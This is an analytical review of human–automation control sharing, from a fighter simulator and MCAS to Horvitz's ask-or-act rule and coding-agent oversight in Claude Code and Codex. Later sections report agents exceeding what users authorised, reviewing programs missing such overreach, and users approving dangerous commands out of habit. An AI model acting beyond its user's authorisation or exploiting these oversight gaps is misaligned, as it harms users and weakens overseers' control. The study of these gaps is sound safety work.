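*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight simulator for studying how a pilot and software should divide control. The pilot flies a Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles and forbidden airspace. In the reference condition, the pilot has no assistance. In the manual condition, the pilot can switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the dynamic condition, the software recommends that it take over, and if the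 pilot accepts, it can fly the aircraft to the next goal.

| Average | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load. But everyone flew the same mission under the three conditions in the same order (reference, manual, dynamic), then repeated the sequence. The dynamic condition always came last of the three, so practice alone could produce this ranking, as in the first test of EMICS.

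The paper does not report the number of participants or any significance tests. Most of the averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, which could mean as few as four people flying each condition twice. The paper also omits how often pilots accepted the recommendations, so it is unclear how much control the software had. The pilots wore sensors for heart activity and blood oxygen in the brain, but the paper does not report those results either.

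The design also allows software to take control by itself when there is no time to ask. The pilot study did not test this mode, which is the most likely to cause a conflict.

### Who can override whom, and for how long

| System | Can the software take control unasked? | How the person overrides it | How long the software keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | Yes | Trim switch for about five seconds, cutout switches for good | Up to 10 seconds or so, again and again |
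| Auto GCAS | Yes | Switch on the stick | A few seconds |
| Driver assistance (No. 171) | Only for some manoeuvres, or if the driver is unresponsive | Steering or pedals | As long as the driver supervises |
| Automated lane keeping (No. 157) | No, but it may block an input about to cause a collision | Steering or braking | Until the driver takes over or the car stops |
| CODA, Proactive-Strong | Yes, for routine tasks | Veto, or reclaiming the task before it starts | Until the task is done |
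| STAR-SKY, dynamic | No | Rejecting the recommendation | Up to the next goal |

In all of these systems, the person can override the software at least most of the time, so the formal right to do so does little to distinguish the safe designs from the dangerous one. The action required to override the software matters more. A driver alarmed by her car will brake or steer, and either gives her control. A pilot whose plane's nose is dropping will pull back on the column, but MCAS on the original 737 MAX was designed to ignore that input. The crew could stop MCAS with the cutout switches, but only after working out what was wrong.

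## How do people and software agents pass control to each other?

Designers of software agents have to decide when a program should act without asking, even if a mistake would only open an unwanted calendar window. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) bases that decision on how likely the user is to want the action and how much harm a wrong choice would do. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened and estimated how likely they were to want their calendar. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

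### Acting, waiting and asking

Suppose LookOut can only act or wait, and the outcomes have these values for the user:

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut waits | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, acting is worth p on average and waiting is worth 1 − 0.8p. The two are equal when p is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so LookOut should act above that threshold and wait below it. In general,

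threshold = loss from acting wrongly / (loss from acting wrongly + loss from waiting wrongly)

Here the losses are 1 and 0.8, but they change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. If a large screen raises the value of an unwanted window from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.38. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window disrupts her more and the threshold rises.

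Now suppose LookOut can also ask. A question is worth 0.8 if she wants the calendar, because she gets it after a short delay, and 0.7 if she doesn't, because she has to stop and say no. The best choice then depends on p as follows:

| Probability that she wants the calendar | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Wait |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Ask |
| Above 0.78 | Act |

At the old threshold of 0.56, asking is worth 0.76 and each alternative is worth 0.56. But if she is so busy that being interrupted lowers the value of asking by another 0.2, asking never beats the better alternative.

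Like cost-based switching in robots, the rule needs a good estimate of what the person will want, but it covers only one action and doesn't account for how long the new arrangement will last. Horvitz found that people spent more time on long emails before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it and counted the silence as a no. The paper reports no test of whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings better, so it supports the rule only by argument.

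### When people choose to switch

Horvitz's rule determines when a program should take the initiative, but a designer might also want to predict when the user will. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a form of chess in which two partners share each move. In "brain" mode, the player chose a type of piece, such as a knight, and a chess engine chose the move. In "hand" mode, the engine chose the type and the player chose the move. The player picked a mode before every turn, so only the player could change the division of control.

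Eight members of a chess club, from beginners to strong club players, each played a full game. Removing first moves and positions that one side had already won left 381 choices, of which 133 were switches.

| Before or during the turn | Switch | No switch | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical spread of gaze (pixels) | 697 | 620 | 0.01 |
| Gaze entropy (how unpredictably the eyes moved) | 5.37 | 4.98 | 0.001 |
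| Fragility of the position (0 to 1) | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
| Estimated surprise in the face (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.055 |
| Change in position after the move (hundredths of a pawn) | −43 | −33 | 0.008 |

Players looked around the board more before they switched, and their moves afterwards were slightly worse. The switch may not have caused the worse moves, since players tended to switch in more delicate positions. The tests also treat 381 turns from eight people as independent, so one or two players who switched often and looked around a lot could account for much of the difference in gaze.

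A model trained on gaze, facial expression and the state of the chess game predicted whether players would switch modes with 64.7% accuracy, or 60.5% without the chess-specific data. Players stayed in the same mode on about 65% of turns, so a program that always predicted "no switch" would have done about as well. The model's F1 scores, which also account for missed switches and false alarms, were 0.63 and 0.65. That program would have scored lower, so the model probably found some pattern in when players switch, but not enough to justify changing the mode on a player's behalf. The training and test data also came from the same games, which makes the task easier than predicting a new player's choices.

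Asking people beforehand did not predict their choices any better. Seven of the eight had said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar strength, but the group chose brain and hand modes almost equally often. Only three people played as they had said they would. In interviews, players said they chose hand mode when they had too many options and brain mode when they wanted to protect a valuable piece.

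### Long tasks and actions already under way

LookOut's actions took seconds, and the user could close the window if she didn't like the result. An agent built on a language model can work for hours, editing files, running programs and sending messages. Mirsky and colleagues say such an agent has to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The agent also has to allow for slow replies, and for actions already under way when the person steps in.

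Suppose a user asks an agent to move five meetings to next week, then stops it after it has emailed the people in three of them. She now controls the last two meetings but can't recall the emails. Stopping halfway may be worse than letting the agent finish. To take over sensibly, she needs a list of what the agent has done, what it has promised and what is still pending. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend that agents track outstanding commitments as well as the state of the work.

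A question that takes a user two seconds to answer at her desk can leave an agent idle for an hour if she is at lunch, and she may have several agents running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own, which is too much work for anyone to watch step by step.

Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gives no matching figure for failed tasks, so this doesn't show how much the interventions helped.

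### Measuring initiative in HAS-Bench

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, test how well agents work with people on 397 tasks, including coding, research proposals and customer service. Another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the person. Besides success, the benchmark measures how the two sides share the work:

- **Initiative entropy** measures how evenly the participants share the initiative.
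- **Human intervention rate** is the human share of all steps.
- **Control request justification** is a rating of whether the agent asked for authorisation at a good time and for a good reason.

Working alone, a GPT-4.1 agent solved 39% of coding tasks and 13% of research tasks. The table shows the results when the agent and the simulated person worked as equal partners, and when the person also volunteered useful information at a fixed point.

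| Measure | Coding, equal partners | Coding, person volunteers | Research, equal partners | Research, person volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 52% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| Initiative entropy | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Human intervention rate | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Control request justification | 0.15 | 0.17 | No requests | No requests |

Entropy doesn't show who has the initiative. In a team of two, it is about 0.8 whether the person starts a quarter of the exchanges or three quarters. It also doesn't measure how much of the work each member does. In the research tasks, the simulated person took only 7% of the steps, although the entropy was close to its maximum.

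With volunteered information, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. Most of the benefit was in coding (19 gained and 6 lost), while in research the gains and losses were nearly equal (8 and 7). Wu and colleagues found that the harmful interventions came too early or distracted the agent with things it didn't need. They ran each task only once per setting, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

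The low justification scores mean that, in coding, the agent mostly asked for permission when it didn't need to. But some permission requests are essential. On 35 tasks with protected actions, such as changing a customer's booking, an agent that could ask only for authorisation never took a protected action without approval. The agent avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of tasks when the person could only answer questions, and in 54% when the person could only comment on drafts.

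These agents are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may ask at better moments. A simulated person also doesn't get tired of approving requests, as a real person might.

### Who interrupts whom?

Developers have begun to publish data on real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It defines a "turn" as the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

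New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without users paying closer attention. Users who have turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it, and some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

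The agent also stopped itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the commonest reasons on each side:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
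| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Under Horvitz's rule, the agent should ask more often on harder tasks if it is less certain about them. But Anthropic acknowledges that the counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

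### Approval requests that people stop reading

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users weren't reading the requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to disagree when there was something substantial to consider.

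Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline over time is less certain than the overall result because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who reached their fiftieth request may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

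Asking is less useful when users don't pay attention to the question. In the LookOut example, a question about an unwanted action was worth 0.7 because the user would say no. If she says no only 13.6% of the time and the action otherwise goes ahead, the question is worth about 0.1, and asking is never the best choice, however likely she is to want the action. With those values, she would have to refuse at least 36% of unwanted actions before asking could be the best choice. Asking less often might make each question more useful, if people then read them.

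Anthropic and OpenAI both have a separate program handle most approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing program approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

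Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that this is better than constant requests but points out that auto mode still lets 11% through.

A program that reviews an agent's actions can misjudge what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test of an early version, the reviewing program missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approving one action also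 doesn't authorise a similar one later.

Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people choose their mode. An engineer interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when the agent can change live systems. If many people do the same, manual approval will look less safe than it is because they use it for riskier work.

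That engineer's habit is a sensible use of Horvitz's rule. If an unwanted action is worth −9 instead of 0 because it deletes something irreplaceable, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 98% sure the user wants the action, assuming the user reads the question. Two other people in the same article keep messages to colleagues under their own control, presumably because sent messages can't be taken back.

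### Which measures of conflict carry over?

The only record of how a person and a software agent pass control to each other is a log of who did what and when. Torque conflict has no equivalent, because the two rarely act on the same thing at the same instant and a typed "stop" has no force to measure.

| Measure for a robot or car | Closest record for a software agent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
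| Opposing forces | None | No shared physical control |
| Overrides | Interruptions and refused requests | Many have nothing to do with disagreement |
| Switches that undo the other agent's last switch | Changes that the user reverses and the agent makes again | The log has to link each change to the one it undoes |
| Steering away from the machine's path | Repeated corrections to the same instruction | Software has to interpret the text |

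Interruptions are the easiest to count, but users supplied missing context or a correction in only about a third of those in Anthropic's data. The 14% in which users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves are ordinary transfers of control.

As with override counts for robots, reversals should be more informative. If a user deletes some code, the agent restores it and the user deletes it again, they are in conflict over control in the strict sense. Version histories could show this cycle clearly, but not who is right, since the agent may have restored the code because the program fails without it. Trębacz and colleagues include user overrides among the things OpenAI monitors but publish no figures for them.

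Both companies already respond to one kind of repeated conflict. Codex stops after repeated denials, and Claude Code returns approval to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. MCAS had no such limit. But the reviewing program issues these blocks, so the conflict is between two pieces of software. In Claude Code, the user may also well approve what the program has just blocked. She might pay more attention to a rare request than to her fiftieth of the day, but the experiment with paid testers didn't test that.

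A correction in words can reveal more than a push on a steering wheel, because a torque sensor can't distinguish between different reasons for objecting. A user who tells an agent "only the local copies" is correcting a misunderstood instruction, while one who says "not yet, I'm still using that file" accepts the goal but objects to the timing.

Logs still don't record when users disagree without acting on it at the time, such as when someone accepts a poor result and rewrites it the next day. In the chess study, players rated their satisfaction with the engine at only 2.6 out of 6. Their choices of mode couldn't have shown this dissatisfaction, because the engine decided half of every move in both modes.
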